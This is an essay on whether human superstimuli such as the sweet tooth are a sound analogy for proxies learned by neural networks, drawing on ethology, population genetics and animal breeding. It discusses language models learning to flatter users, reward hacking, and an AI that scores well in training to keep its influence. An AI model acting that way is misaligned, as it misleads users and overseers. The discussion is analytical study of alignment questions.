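# Where the comparison between human superstimuli and gradient descent breaks down

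## Superstimuli and the comparison with trained networks

A superstimulus, or supernormal stimulus, draws a stronger response than the natural stimulus for which the response evolved. The standard example comes from egg-rolling in birds. A greylag goose that sees an egg outside its nest rolls it back in with a stereotyped movement, which Niko Tinbergen and Konrad Lorenz described in a 1938 article. Lorenz found that a gigantic egg set off the same movement, according to the online textbook Psych Web. According to Macmillan's biology textbook, many birds respond most to the largest round object available, and a soccer ball draws the egg-rolling movement more strongly than a normal egg does.

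Some writers on artificial intelligence, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that people crave ice cream because a taste for sugar and fat once led their ancestors to nourishing food. They take such cravings as evidence that a trained neural network will also pursue something other than what its developers trained it for. Critics reply that natural selection and the training of a network are too different for us to learn much about one from the other.

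### What the birds respond to

Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, argued that innate behaviour responds to only a few parts of a situation, which he called sign stimuli, and that the animal ignores the rest even when its senses register them. Gulls and many other ground-nesting birds will try to incubate objects of widely varying size and colour, as long as they are rounded. An English robin holding a territory attacks a bare tuft of red breast feathers but ignores a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast. Tinbergen's pupil Gerard Baerends later extended this method. He decorated about two hundred fake eggs, made others that were square or gigantic, and swapped them for real ones in a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling (University of Groningen, *Baerends' eggs*).

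For the gull, roundness is a proxy, meaning a feature that accompanied the real target during selection and that the animal responds to instead of the target. A proxy in a network is defined the same way, with training in place of selection.

A proxy produces a superstimulus only when the animal responds more to the wrong object than to the right one, as the goose does. A gull that accepts any rounded object is merely undiscriminating. Macmillan's explanation is that selection probably favoured geese that responded to large eggs, and no goose egg ever grows to the size of a soccer ball. Within the range of real eggs, "the bigger the better" and "the bigger the better, up to a limit" lead to the same behaviour, so selection could not favour the limit.

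*Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions*, a study of a fish that lives in empty snail shells, proposes that preferences for exaggerated stimuli may arise when, under realistic conditions, the benefit of preferring a slightly exaggerated stimulus outweighs the disadvantage of sometimes choosing one that is too exaggerated. The experimenters printed replica shells with features up to three standard deviations above the population average. Most commonly, the fish's preference kept increasing up to the most extreme shell offered.

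Exaggerating a stimulus does not always strengthen the response, though. Cuckoo chicks' begging calls spur their foster parents to bring more food, but when researchers played such calls to barn swallows, which cuckoos seldom parasitise, the parents did not feed their young more, and the males fed them less. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* reports that the team had predicted the opposite. So we cannot predict which exaggerations will exploit an animal just from knowing that it relies on a proxy.

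### How selection and training work

Natural selection requires heritable differences between individuals, and genes that help their carriers leave more descendants become more common. The process involves no foresight. Biologists measure success by inclusive genetic fitness, which is how well an organism's genes spread through its own offspring and those of its relatives. In *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), Yudkowsky explains the human sweet tooth as the result of one ancestor who liked sugar eating an apple and reproducing, then another doing the same, until after a few thousand generations the whole population carried the gene. The gene builds a molecular sensor connected to the brain's reward circuitry, the largely inherited systems that mark some experiences as rewarding and so steer learning within a lifetime. The sensor affects food-seeking indirectly, by making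 the animal want more of whatever resembles the food it has just eaten.

Gradient descent is the usual way to train a neural network, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable values called weights. Large language models have billions or trillions of them. Training requires a measure of error. In pretraining, the first phase of training a language model, the error is low when the network gives a high probability to the word, or piece of a word, that comes next in a text. Gradient descent computes how a small change in each weight would change the error, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. Each weight *w* becomes *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the error, ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the error rises as *w* rises, and *η* is a small step size. The computer then repeats the calculation on the next batch of text.

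Reinforcement learning (RL) replaces the correct answer with a score, called the reward. The system acts, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. With language models, gradient descent still adjusts the network, and only the source of the signal differs. That signal often comes from people who give answers a thumbs-up or pick the better of two. Since people cannot judge millions of answers, developers commonly train a second network on a sample of human judgements and use this reward model to score the rest. They often add a penalty that grows steeply when the language model produces text it would hardly ever have produced before RL.

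### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a long version of the argument. It begins with squirrels, which were likelier to survive the winter if they hid nuts, and so a compulsion to hide nuts spread. Hiding nuts as part of a plan to have descendants would take a brain that had concepts of winter, eating and mating and grasped how they connect, and the ancestors of squirrels had to get through winters long before any such brain existed. The instinct they got instead is crude. In the few studies that Yudkowsky and Soares cite, squirrels fail to recover more than 70 per cent of the nuts they hide. Beavers, similarly, plug holes when they hear running water and ignore a visible leak if the experimenter has made it silent.

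They argue that human taste developed in the same way. Connecting the taste of sugar to an existing pleasure system took only a small genetic change. A taste for nutrition as such would have required genes that built the concept of health, supplied knowledge of which foods are healthy, and linked that knowledge to appetite.

1. Natural selection preserves whichever heritable mechanism raises reproduction under the conditions of the time, and it reaches a simple drive toward a proxy far more easily than a mind that understands fitness and aims at it.
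2. Humans therefore want tasty food, friendship and many other things that once went along with fitness. They do not organise their lives around fitness itself.
3. Intelligence and technology then created options, junk food among them, in which the proxies and fitness come apart, and people often follow the proxies.
4. Gradient descent resembles natural selection in the relevant respect. It strengthens whatever internal mechanism most easily improves the score, and developers neither choose that mechanism nor know what it is.
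5. AI systems will become far more capable, and will then have options that they did not have in training.

The conclusion is that a highly capable AI will pursue proxies that differ from what its developers wanted, and that the developers will not be able to predict them.

Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that the gap between what people pursued and what helped them was small in the ancestral environment but became large once technology produced Oreos and Doritos. Machine learning researchers call the underlying condition distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it operates in later.

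The argument depends mostly on the claim that gradient descent resembles natural selection, and Yudkowsky and Soares support that claim with more than the example of squirrels. They also point out that the training data for a language model are ambiguous. "Do what is genuinely helpful" and "do what makes the human say you are being helpful" fit the data equally well, much as two rules about egg size fit the same range of real eggs. This point does not rely on biology, so it would hold even if the comparison with evolution failed. For example, developers often reinforced language models for flattering users, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the models ended up with something like a basic drive to flatter, which goes badly wrong with a user at risk of psychosis.

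Flattery by a trained network is weaker evidence for the squirrel story than it looks. If raters rewarded flattery, the network is doing what the score favoured, and its behaviour can be explained without supposing that training produced a drive that departs from the score. The squirrel's instinct and the human sweet tooth, by contrast, depart from fitness, which is what selection favoured.

The sharpest disagreement is over how much one historical case can establish. *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist about AI, presents both sides. The pessimist argues that human evolution is the only known example of an outer optimisation process producing general intelligence, and that this intelligence did not end up wanting what the process had selected for. The optimist replies that training usually does produce what developers train for. For example, researchers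 inspected a network trained on modular arithmetic and found that it had learned an algorithm for modular arithmetic. She rejects the idea that a system will simply come to value whatever the trainer rewards, but she thinks people can learn to predict what a given kind of training will produce. She adds that aliens who watched early humans could have guessed that civilised humans would care about sex and sugar and not about gene frequencies. The two also disagree about what counts as the training target in the human case, and so about whether liking ice cream is a training failure.

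### The ice cream example

The food example is older than the current debate about language models. Yudkowsky used it in two 2007 essays, neither of them about AI. The first, *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization*, published on 16 March, was about markets, and especially video games so absorbing that some players had died after days without rest. Yudkowsky wrote that a candy bar holds more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than anything in the ancestral environment, and he already used the vocabulary of machine learning, calling the candy bar a point that "wasn't in the training dataset". He added ice cream that November in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, calling a scoop of it a superstimulus on the same grounds. That essay defended a maxim of the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, that organisms carry out the adaptations they inherited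 and do not calculate how to maximise their fitness.

The psychologist Deirdre Barrett, writing in The Scientist about her book *Supernormal Stimuli*, extended the idea of superstimuli from animals to human instincts for food, sex and territory. *Why do Big Macs taste so good?* offers a supporting anecdote. When asked whether the Ache, a South American people who were foragers when researchers first studied them, would enjoy a Big Mac, an anthropologist who had lived with them said they would love one and would kill you for it.

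The claim about ingredients was wrong, as Yudkowsky has conceded. Foragers could get both honey and animal fat. Honey is about 82 per cent sugar and animal fat is nearly all fat, so an equal mixture has about twice the sugar and several times the fat of typical ice cream. The 2025 book instead uses the example to suggest that an alien who knew humans evolved to crave fat, sugar and salt might predict that they would love bear fat with honey and salt flakes, and would fail to predict ice cream.

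A reader then made the dish. *And it was surprisingly good* reports that around ten people tried it and six filled in a survey. Two preferred it to ice cream, three preferred ice cream, and one scored them equally. Yudkowsky replied that nobody sells it in supermarkets, which he took as better evidence of what people want. The tasting is weak evidence because the tasters were volunteers at a gathering of bloggers and were comparing a novelty with their memory of ice cream. The dish's absence from supermarkets is not conclusive either, because bears are harder to farm than cows.

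The revision changes what the ice cream example can support. In 2007 it illustrated exaggeration, where more of what the ancestral environment had offered produces a stronger response. In the later version it illustrates how hard it is to predict in detail what a set of inherited drives will favour once new options appear. A network could fit only one of these descriptions. It might respond ever more strongly to an exaggerated feature that its developers know well, or it might come to favour something nobody had thought of.

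LessWrong's glossary defines superstimuli as modern inventions that satisfy desires better than anything ancestral but damage survival, reproduction or other high-level goals. The biologists' definition requires only the stronger response, not harm. This report treats harm separately and calls it proxy exploitation, meaning behaviour that scores well on a proxy but fails the target the proxy stood for.

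### What corresponds to what

The comparison pairs the parts of one process with the parts of the other.

| In human evolution | In a trained network |
|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent, in pretraining or in RL |
| Inclusive genetic fitness | The training objective: low error or high reward |
| The genome | The weights |
| The ancestral environment | The training data and tasks |
| Sweetness, a proxy for nutrition | A learned proxy, such as approval in place of helpfulness |
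| Ice cream | An input or a behaviour that exploits the proxy |

The genome and the weights are the most loosely matched pair in the comparison. *natural selection vs gradient descent*, a question on LessWrong, objects that selection shapes the brain's architecture, its starting state and its rules for learning. Engineers choose the equivalents for a network before gradient descent begins. On that view, evolution is a two-level optimisation in which a slow outer process shapes a faster inner process of learning, and gradient descent is more like the learning a brain does within one lifetime.

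"Ice cream", for its part, can stand for either of two things in a network, and arguments about the comparison often slide between them.

A superstimulus can mean an input to which a finished network over-responds. Image classifiers that do well on natural photographs can give nonsense answers to images constructed to fool them, as the optimist in *The Standard Analogy* concedes. By then the network's weights are fixed, and a person or a program searches for an input outside the range that the network learned from. Food companies search in much the same way for products that suit an inherited palate. In 2007, Yudkowsky described tastiness as something that manufacturers had reverse-engineered. One can also search this way for inputs that a language model prefers.

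"Ice cream" can also mean a behaviour that exploits the score during training. This kind of exploit can emerge without anyone searching for it from outside. The network produces many different answers, one kind earns reward for a bad reason, and the next update makes that kind more likely. Researchers call it reward hacking when a network earns reward in training or testing in a way its designers did not intend. Flattery that wins a thumbs-up from raters is a mild case.

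Overeating ice cream does nothing for a person's fitness and may reduce it, so selection, given enough time, would work against the craving. Flattery that wins approval, however, raises the score used in training, so more training strengthens it. The human craving reflects a gap between the score (fitness) and what the organism came to want, whereas reward hacking often reflects a gap between what the designers wanted and what they measured. Researchers call the gap between the designers' goal and their measure a failure of outer alignment. They use "failure of inner alignment" for cases where the network has learned to pursue something other than the score. Natural selection had no designer, so the human case has no counterpart to a failure of outer alignment.

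One habit can involve both an exploited score and an unusual input. A language model may learn to flatter during RL because flattery earns high ratings from ordinary people having ordinary conversations. The worst harm comes after release, when the model flatters a user on the edge of psychosis, an input unlike those it trained on.

The distinction matters because the alleged differences between evolution and training affect the two cases differently. While a network is still training, its developers can change the score or penalise the exploit, so it makes sense to ask whether further training would remove it. When a finished network receives an input that someone has optimised against it, the network is no longer being trained, and its position is much closer to that of a shopper with inherited tastes.

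### The alleged differences

Critics of the comparison usually appeal to three differences, one of which is timing. The human palate took shape before modern food existed, and Yudkowsky and Grognor write in *Adaptation Executors* that evolution works too slowly to re-adapt our taste buds to so recent a change. Biologists call this interval, when a population has met a new condition but has not yet adapted to it, evolutionary lag. By contrast, developers who find a network exploiting a proxy can keep training it.

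Natural selection and gradient descent also differ in what they change. Selection alters genes, which build a brain that then learns for itself, while gradient descent adjusts a network's weights directly.

The remaining difference is the optimiser's strength, meaning how finely it can adjust behaviour and how much information it draws from its data. Critics argue that gradient descent is much more precise than evolution and so should leave fewer unintended drives.

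Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of this. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another part of the book's supplement, they stress that selection has to work through a small genome, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter and can learn far more from its data than selection can. But they draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that a small genome favoured simple solutions, and that for our ancestors one simple way to look like a good friend was to be one. Gradient descent can store a vast number of conversational patterns in a network, so the network can behave like a friend without being one.

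## How far natural selection can respond to modern superstimuli

Both critics and defenders of the comparison sometimes say that human evolution ended before ice cream existed. This can mean that selection on human appetites has stopped, in which case people resemble a network that has finished training. It can also mean that selection continues but hasn't yet caught up with modern food. People would then resemble a network partway through training, and the craving for ice cream might eventually fade.

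### Whether selection has stopped

*Population decline* argues that natural selection no longer favours genes that help people conceive. Most children in rich countries now survive to adulthood, and the number a couple has may not reflect their natural fertility. A couple who could easily have a large family may choose to have no children, while a couple who could not conceive unaided may have three with medical help. On this view, harmful mutations in the genes that support reproduction will build up.

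The argument does not apply to the rest of the genome, because selection does not require early deaths. Differences in reproduction are enough, as Courtiol, Tropf and Mills (2016) note in *When genes and environment disagree*. *The Biodemography of Fertility* describes how differences in survival mattered less, and differences in family size mattered more, as child mortality fell. Some people still have no children, while others have five. Any heritable trait that is correlated with family size is under selection, whether or not it causes the difference.

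Contraception has changed which traits lead people to have more children. A desire for sex used to be enough to produce children, so it served as a proxy for reproduction much as sweetness did for nutrition. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists several explanations for small modern families. One is "adaptive lag", the idea that contraception has separated sex from reproduction and that selection never shaped human psychology to aim at a particular family size. Another is that jobs in a market economy reward skills, so parents put more and more into acquiring them.

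An inherited wish for children may now affect family size more than an inherited appetite for sex. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* reports that researchers looking for a genetic link between parents' and children's family sizes most often cite this kind of disposition. If it is heritable, selection now favours people who want children, a goal closer to reproductive success than sex is.

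### How fast a trait can change

Animal breeders use a short formula to predict how far a herd will change in one generation, and biologists apply it to other populations too. The breeder's equation is

R = h²S

The selection differential, *S*, is the gap between the parents' average for a trait, counting each parent once per child, and the average of everyone in their generation. The heritability, *h²*, is the share of the variation between individuals that comes from the additive effects of their genes. *R* is the resulting shift in the next generation's average. Parents may be above average partly because of upbringing or luck, and their children don't inherit that part, so only the fraction *h²* of the gap carries over. A breeder can make *S* large by choosing which animals reproduce, but in a human population *S* depends on who happens to have more children.

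As a hypothetical example, suppose that a liking for very sweet food has a heritability of 0.3, and that people who like it less have slightly more children, enough to put the parents' average liking 0.05 standard deviations below the general average. The liking then falls by 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 standard deviations per generation, or 0.12 in eight generations (about 200 years). Someone with an average sweet tooth today would be at about the 55th percentile of that later population. A fall of one standard deviation would take about 67 generations, or nearly 1,700 years, if both numbers stayed constant.

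Supermarket ice cream has been around for far fewer than eight generations. That is too few to tell from people's appetites today whether selection has stopped or has only just begun to respond. The evidence has to come from who has children and which genes they carry.

### Selection in living people

Family size is only weakly heritable. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* cites a heritability estimate of about 0.15, from a study of the intervals between births that controlled carefully for outside influences. According to the paper, birth control added non-genetic differences in family size while only some couples used it, then reduced the differences that selection could act on once nearly everyone used it.

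*Evidence of directional and stabilizing selection in contemporary humans* (Sanjak, Sidorenko and colleagues, 2018) gives a lower estimate, which counts only the effects of common genetic variants. It puts the heritability of relative family size, meaning a person's number of children divided by the average, at 0.056 in women and 0.033 in men, both clearly above zero. Theory predicts low values for a trait so close to fitness, since selection tends to remove heritable differences.

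To find out which traits selection is changing, researchers often build a polygenic score. The score adds up many of a person's genetic variants, weighting each by how strongly it correlates with a trait such as height. Researchers then check whether people with higher scores have more children.

Beauchamp's 2016 paper, *Genetic evidence for natural selection in humans in the contemporary United States*, tested for selection on seven traits, including body mass index (BMI), blood glucose and cholesterol. The participants were Americans of European ancestry born between 1931 and 1953. The clearest result was for education rather than a trait related to food. Selection was lowering the genetic score for education at a rate equivalent to about a month and a half less schooling per generation, while actual schooling rose by far more than that.

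Sanjak and colleagues used a sample nearly a hundred times as large, from the UK Biobank, a health study of more than 500,000 people. They compared family size with measured traits in 217,728 women and 158,638 men. Selection was pushing the average up or down for 23 of 37 traits in women and 21 of 33 in men, though many of these traits overlap. The effects were small. Women with one standard deviation more education than average had about 6 per cent fewer children. Women one standard deviation taller than average had 2.8 per cent fewer children, while men one standard deviation taller had 2.2 per cent more. When a trait is measured in standard deviations, the proportional difference in number of children equals the selection differential, so the 0.05 in the invented example is realistic.

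In Britain, natural selection seems to favour the genes of heavier people rather than work against overeating. The genetic correlation between BMI and family size was 0.31 in men and 0.10 in women, though the result for women missed the study's threshold for significance. The sample included only women who had reached 45 and men who had reached 50, so the data exclude deaths before those ages. Heart disease at 60 rarely changes how many children a person has.

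A second form of the breeder's equation gives a rough speed for this change. The shift in a trait equals its genetic covariance with relative family size, which we can write as

R = r · h₁ · h₂ · σ

Here *r* is the genetic correlation, *h₁* and *h₂* are the square roots of the heritabilities of the trait and of family size, and *σ* is the standard deviation of relative family size. If we use illustrative values of 0.25 for the heritability of BMI and 0.65 for *σ*, and the British estimates for the other quantities, selection among men would raise BMI by about 0.018 standard deviations per generation and selection among women by about 0.008. Children get half their genes from each parent, so the expected shift is the average, about 0.013. This is close to the speed in the invented example, but the change is towards a heavier population.

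Food may have little to do with why genes associated with a high BMI are spreading. Their carriers could be having more children because they tend to leave school earlier and start families sooner. In *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022) tested 33 polygenic scores against number of children in 348,595 British people and found significant selection on 23. People whose scores predict higher earnings, more education and better health tended to have fewer children, and the pattern was much the same in their parents' generation. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui argue that a higher wage makes children more affordable but also means parents give up more earnings to spend time raising them, and that for poorer people the lost earnings outweigh the gain in income. Selection was indeed much stronger among people with low incomes, and many of its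 effects changed direction among women who had their first child later. Education accounted for about a quarter of the typical effect.

*Natural Selection Across Three Generations of Americans* (2024) found the same overall relation to education in the United States, but only about half of the economic theory's detailed predictions held, so the cause of the pattern is less certain than its direction.

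These studies share some weaknesses. UK Biobank volunteers are healthier than the general population, and when Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui corrected for who takes part, their estimates grew by 48 per cent on average. They concluded that it is probably too early to say whether modern selection changes population averages enough to matter. *Distinct genetic architecture in the tails of complex traits* adds that present-day family size is only a limited snapshot of past selection, because social structure affects family size and causation can run in both directions. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the view that selection on humans has stopped.

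A response to selection can also be hard to see because culture changes faster. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* points out that selection strongly favours women who have children early, yet women in Europe and the United States had their first child increasingly late in the second half of the twentieth century. The breeder's equation predicts the genetic part of a change, with the environment held constant. If sugar consumption fell next century, taxes and new drugs could easily have caused the drop before selection had any noticeable effect.

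### Diet and alcohol since farming began

In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) examined DNA from 15,836 people from Europe and the Near East who lived over the past 18,000 years. They tested whether each genetic variant became consistently more or less common over time, beyond what migration and mixing between populations would explain. They found 479 places in the genome where the probability of directional selection exceeded 99 per cent.

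The polygenic score for body fat fell by about one standard deviation over ten thousand years. At the study's 29 years per generation, that is about 0.003 standard deviations per generation, a fifth of the speed in the invented example. The "thrifty genes" hypothesis might explain the fall. It holds that genes for storing fat helped hunter-gatherers through lean times and became harmful once people produced their own food. But skeletons show that early European farmers often went short of food too. The score is also based on how the variants affect people in industrial societies, and they may have affected Bronze Age farmers quite differently.

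*Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans* reports that selection on the BMI score in men has since reversed in modern populations. Appetite will not necessarily shrink steadily until it fits the new diet, because the traits that lead to more children can change first.

Some adaptation to farmed food appears to be continuing. Variants near the gene *FADS1* speed up the body's production of certain unsaturated fatty acids, which probably helped people who ate mostly plants. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, estimate that the favoured version has had an advantage of around 1 per cent in Europe. The same region of the genome has one of the strongest associations with number of children in living people, according to *Unveiling recent and ongoing adaptive selection in human populations*. However,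 this adaptation affects how the body handles food, and does not show whether people's tastes changed.

Alcohol is a closer parallel to a superstimulus, since overripe fruit contains a little of it and brewing supplies far more. In the liver, an enzyme encoded by the gene *ADH1B* turns alcohol into toxic acetaldehyde, and a second enzyme, encoded by *ALDH2*, removes the acetaldehyde. One variant of *ADH1B* speeds up the first step, so acetaldehyde builds up, the drinker's face flushes, and carriers are less likely to become alcoholics. *Distinguishing between Selective Sweeps from Standing Variation and from a De Novo Mutation* discusses a Chinese sample in which this variant accounts for 71 per cent of the copies of the gene, and its analysis clearly rejected chance as the explanation for the variant's spread.

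*Recent Selection on a Class I ADH Locus Distinguishes Southwest Asian Populations* found that the DNA around the variant differs between Southwest and East Asia, which suggests that selection favoured it separately in each region. Akbari and colleagues found that selection in West Eurasia favoured an *ADH1B* variant linked to a lower risk of alcoholism, with an advantage of 2.3 per cent, well above the median of 0.86 per cent for the variants they detected. Colbran and colleagues found that selection in East Asia grew stronger between 100 and 150 generations ago, very roughly three to four thousand years ago.

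Researchers disagree about why the variant spread. *The ADH1B Arg47His polymorphism in East Asian populations* ties it to rice farming. Early farmers in southern China fermented rice to preserve it and make it more nourishing, but people who regularly ate and drank fermented rice risked addiction, organ damage and harm to unborn children. According to the Southwest Asian study, however, resistance to alcoholism is unlikely to have been a selective factor in itself. *Exploring the genetic diversity of the Japanese population* describes a rival hypothesis, that acetaldehyde in the blood protected rice farmers against parasites. It also cites work that dates the start of selection on *ADH1B* to before Japan's Jomon period, and so before rice farming. A variant could have begun to spread for one reason and then spread faster for another, so the early date does not rule out a role for rice farming.

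If alcohol was the cause, selection favoured an available variant of one enzyme that penalises drinking by making it unpleasant but leaves the rest of alcohol's appeal alone. People without the variant still find alcohol attractive after thousands of years of brewing.

### Animals that meet artificial stimuli

In 1983 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described male jewel beetles in Western Australia trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and shiny, with rows of small glass bumps near the base. Female jewel beetles are also brown and shiny, with dimpled backs, but they are far smaller than a bottle. Males had no reason to avoid an object that was too big, just as geese had no reason to avoid an egg the size of a football.

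Biologists call this an evolutionary trap: a changed environment makes a formerly useful preference lead animals to a harmful choice. A male on a bottle is wasting time he could spend with a female, so males that are harder to fool should leave more offspring. But Gwynne and Rentz reported a field observation and did not follow the population over the years, so we know from their report that the beetles fell into the trap, but not whether they have begun to evolve out of it.

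Australian snakes provide evidence that natural selection can change an appetite quickly. People brought cane toads to Queensland in 1935, and the toads' poison kills many predators that eat them. Ben Phillips and Richard Shine compared red-bellied black snakes from areas with and without toads. Snakes from the areas with toads tolerated the poison better and were less willing to eat toads. In laboratory tests the snakes did not learn to avoid toads or build up resistance through exposure, so Phillips and Shine concluded that the population had evolved, in fewer than 23 generations. The change was probably this fast because *S* was large. A snake that eats a large toad often dies, so one meal can decide whether it reproduces, whereas a person who eats ice cream every day may well have as many children as anyone else.

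Adaptation can also lead a population into a trap. Michael Singer and Camille Parmesan followed a colony of checkerspot butterflies in a Nevada meadow where cattle ranching had introduced a European plantain. Caterpillars survived better on the plantain than on the native plant, and over decades the females evolved to lay their eggs only on it. When the ranching stopped, grass grew up and shaded the plantains, the caterpillars became too cold, and the colony died out. Selection had closely matched the butterflies to the available food, which made them dependent on a food source that people could remove within a few years.

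### Cuckoos and their hosts

Neither the beetles nor the toads have lived with their new conditions for long. Cuckoos have exploited other birds for far longer than people have eaten processed food. A female common cuckoo lays an egg in the nest of a smaller bird such as a reed warbler. After hatching, the young cuckoo pushes the other eggs and chicks out of the nest, and the foster parents feed it until it is several times their size. Its rapid begging call sounds like a whole brood of warblers. A pair that accepts a cuckoo usually loses its entire brood.

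Many hosts throw out eggs that look wrong. Others accept them, including the dunnock, which incubates speckled cuckoo eggs among its own plain blue ones. Even hosts that are good at spotting a strange egg almost never reject a common cuckoo chick.

The lag account of this behaviour holds that hosts would do better to reject foreign eggs, but the genetic variants they need have not yet arisen or have not had time to spread. Stephen Rothstein put real and imitation eggs of the North American cowbird, which also lays in other birds' nests, into the nests of many species. Nearly every species either accepted almost all of them or rejected almost all of them. This fits the lag account well, because the ability to reject foreign eggs is so advantageous that it spreads quickly once some birds have it, so we should seldom find a species in between.

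Observations from Japan also support this. Cuckoos there began using azure-winged magpies as hosts only in recent decades, and Hiroshi Nakamura found that the magpies rejected cuckoo eggs more often in areas where the cuckoos had been present for longer. Part of that increase could be due to learning, since the change took only a few generations.

The equilibrium account holds that acceptance can be the better policy, because a host that rejects eggs will sometimes reject its own. Suppose that a correct rejection saves three chicks on average, and that a bird inclined to reject loses 0.2 chicks on average through mistakes whenever its nest has no cuckoo egg. These numbers are invented. If a fraction *p* of nests contain a cuckoo egg, rejecting pays only when

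3p > 0.2(1 − p)

which means when *p* is above about 6 per cent. Where cuckoos are rarer than that, selection favours birds that accept. No amount of further time would change this, although a cuckoo egg remains a disaster for any pair that gets one.

If the equilibrium account is right, hosts should reject eggs more readily when the risk of parasitism is higher. Nicholas Davies and Michael Brooke found that reed warblers were more likely to reject a model egg after they had seen a stuffed cuckoo at the nest. Arnon Lotem and colleagues found that the great reed warblers that accepted cuckoo eggs in Japan were mostly young females, who may still have been learning what their own eggs looked like. Neither finding is what we would expect if these species lacked the ability to reject. Evolutionary lag still seems the more likely explanation for why dunnocks accept cuckoo eggs, because their own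 eggs look so different that mistakes should be rare.

Lotem extended the argument to chicks in 1993. A bird that learns the look of its eggs from its first clutch runs little risk, because even a parasitised clutch contains mostly its own eggs. Learning to recognise chicks is riskier, because a cuckoo in the first nest will have removed the other eggs and chicks by the time the parents could learn. Parents that learned from that nest would take the cuckoo as their model and later reject their own young.

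A simplified calculation shows how bad this would be. Let *p* again be the share of nests with a cuckoo, and let a successful brood be worth 1. Compare a bird that learns from its first brood with one that accepts every chick. With probability 1 − *p* the learner's first brood is its own. In each later nest it then gains only when a cuckoo appears, which happens with probability *p*. By that time its own chicks are dead, so the gain *b* is just the care it saves by giving up on the cuckoo. With probability *p* the first brood is a cuckoo, and the learner then throws away every healthy brood it later has. The expected difference per later nest is

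p(1 − p)b − p(1 − p) = p(1 − p)(b − 1)

This is negative whenever *b* is less than 1, however common cuckoos are. Selection favours learning to recognise chicks only if getting rid of a cuckoo benefits the host more than raising a whole brood. Feeding any chick in the nest can therefore be as good for hosts as any rule based on learning, and continued selection would preserve the behaviour that the cuckoo exploits.

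The result depends on the learning rule, and at least one host rejects parasite chicks in another way. Naomi Langmore and colleagues reported in 2003 that superb fairy-wrens in Australia abandoned 40 per cent of nests that held a lone chick of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, their usual parasite. They abandoned every nest that held a lone chick of the shining bronze-cuckoo, which parasitises them only occasionally, and never deserted their own broods. A parent can use the number of chicks in the nest as a clue without having learned what its own young look like. The usual parasite's greater success suggests that it has evolved to resemble a fairy-wren chick more closely, so a host that evolves a defence may face a parasite that adapts in turn.

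In a 2001 model of how strong a parasite's signals can become, Øistein Holen and colleagues found that hosts do best to accept exaggerated signals up to a threshold, which depends on how common parasitism is. A parasite that exceeds the threshold reveals itself as a parasite. Selection on the hosts therefore limits the exploitation without ending it.

Weakening the human sweet tooth may have a similar drawback. A gene that did so might also reduce a baby's appetite for breast milk, which is sweet, or a child's for fruit. If the resulting harm to reproduction exceeded any harm from ice cream, the craving would persist no matter how long selection acted on it. Whether penalising an exploit in a network has a comparable drawback depends on how much useful behaviour the penalty also suppresses.

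## Selective breeding toward a chosen target

Animal breeding works by the same mechanism as natural selection, and a breeder has no finer control over an animal's instincts than evolution does. But a breeder chooses which animals reproduce, and can choose differently if the results disappoint. We can therefore use breeding records to see what ongoing selection toward a chosen target achieves without the extra precision of gradient descent. If breeders usually get the temperament they select for, the human craving for ice cream is a poor guide to what deliberate training will produce.

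### The argument that training resembles breeding

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls natural selection a relatively weak analogy for machine learning, mainly because developers can deliberately shape training. He thinks animal breeding would be a better analogy, and that it suggests "a different and much more tentative conclusion". If humans were bred to be friendly and corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction, he expects that they would quite likely be both, at least across the range of behaviour that humans show today. If the smartest of the friendly humans ran the breeding programme carefully throughout, he thinks it would plausibly break down only very far beyond current human abilities.

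That estimate is a judgement, and Christiano says that he states most of his disagreements without argument. But it rests on a premise he gives elsewhere in the list, that developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases, so they don't need to train it at a low level of intelligence and then rely on it at a high one. In an earlier online discussion, he also wrote that training an AI to be corrigible is much closer to breeding a creature for docility than to breeding it to care about some particular complex thing.

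Christiano does not conclude that training is safe. He agrees with Yudkowsky that rewarding an AI does not generally make it want reward, and that a sufficiently capable AI could have almost any motivation and still score well in training, because scoring well would help it keep its influence. Breeding is not a precedent for this danger, because dogs do not behave well in order to be allowed to breed.

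*selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, uses dogs to develop the comparison. Breeders control their animals' surroundings, much as developers choose the text for pretraining and the tasks and reward models for RL. Over some ten thousand years of living with people, dogs have developed smaller adrenal glands than wolves and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol. Seeing a human face triggers a strong response in dogs of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. Many modern breeds rarely attack people unprompted, and most of the breeds that do were bred for aggression.

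According to the post, selection fitted dogs to behave well in the settings where people kept them, so it is misleading to say that it optimised them for genetic fitness in general. We should therefore judge dogs by how well they get on with humans, and a trained network by whether it behaves as its developers intended rather than by whether it wants to maximise its reward.

This reply concedes part of Yudkowsky and Soares's case. A dog that likes people has no wish to satisfy a breeder, so selection again produced drives that only accompany whatever it favoured. The breeder wanted those drives, but they could still lead to outcomes he wouldn't like. The post gives the example of dogs with superhuman intelligence that replace humanity with better owners. It argues that breeders would have plenty of time to improve the dogs' goals while making them more intelligent, which is close to Christiano's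 premise.

### The farm foxes

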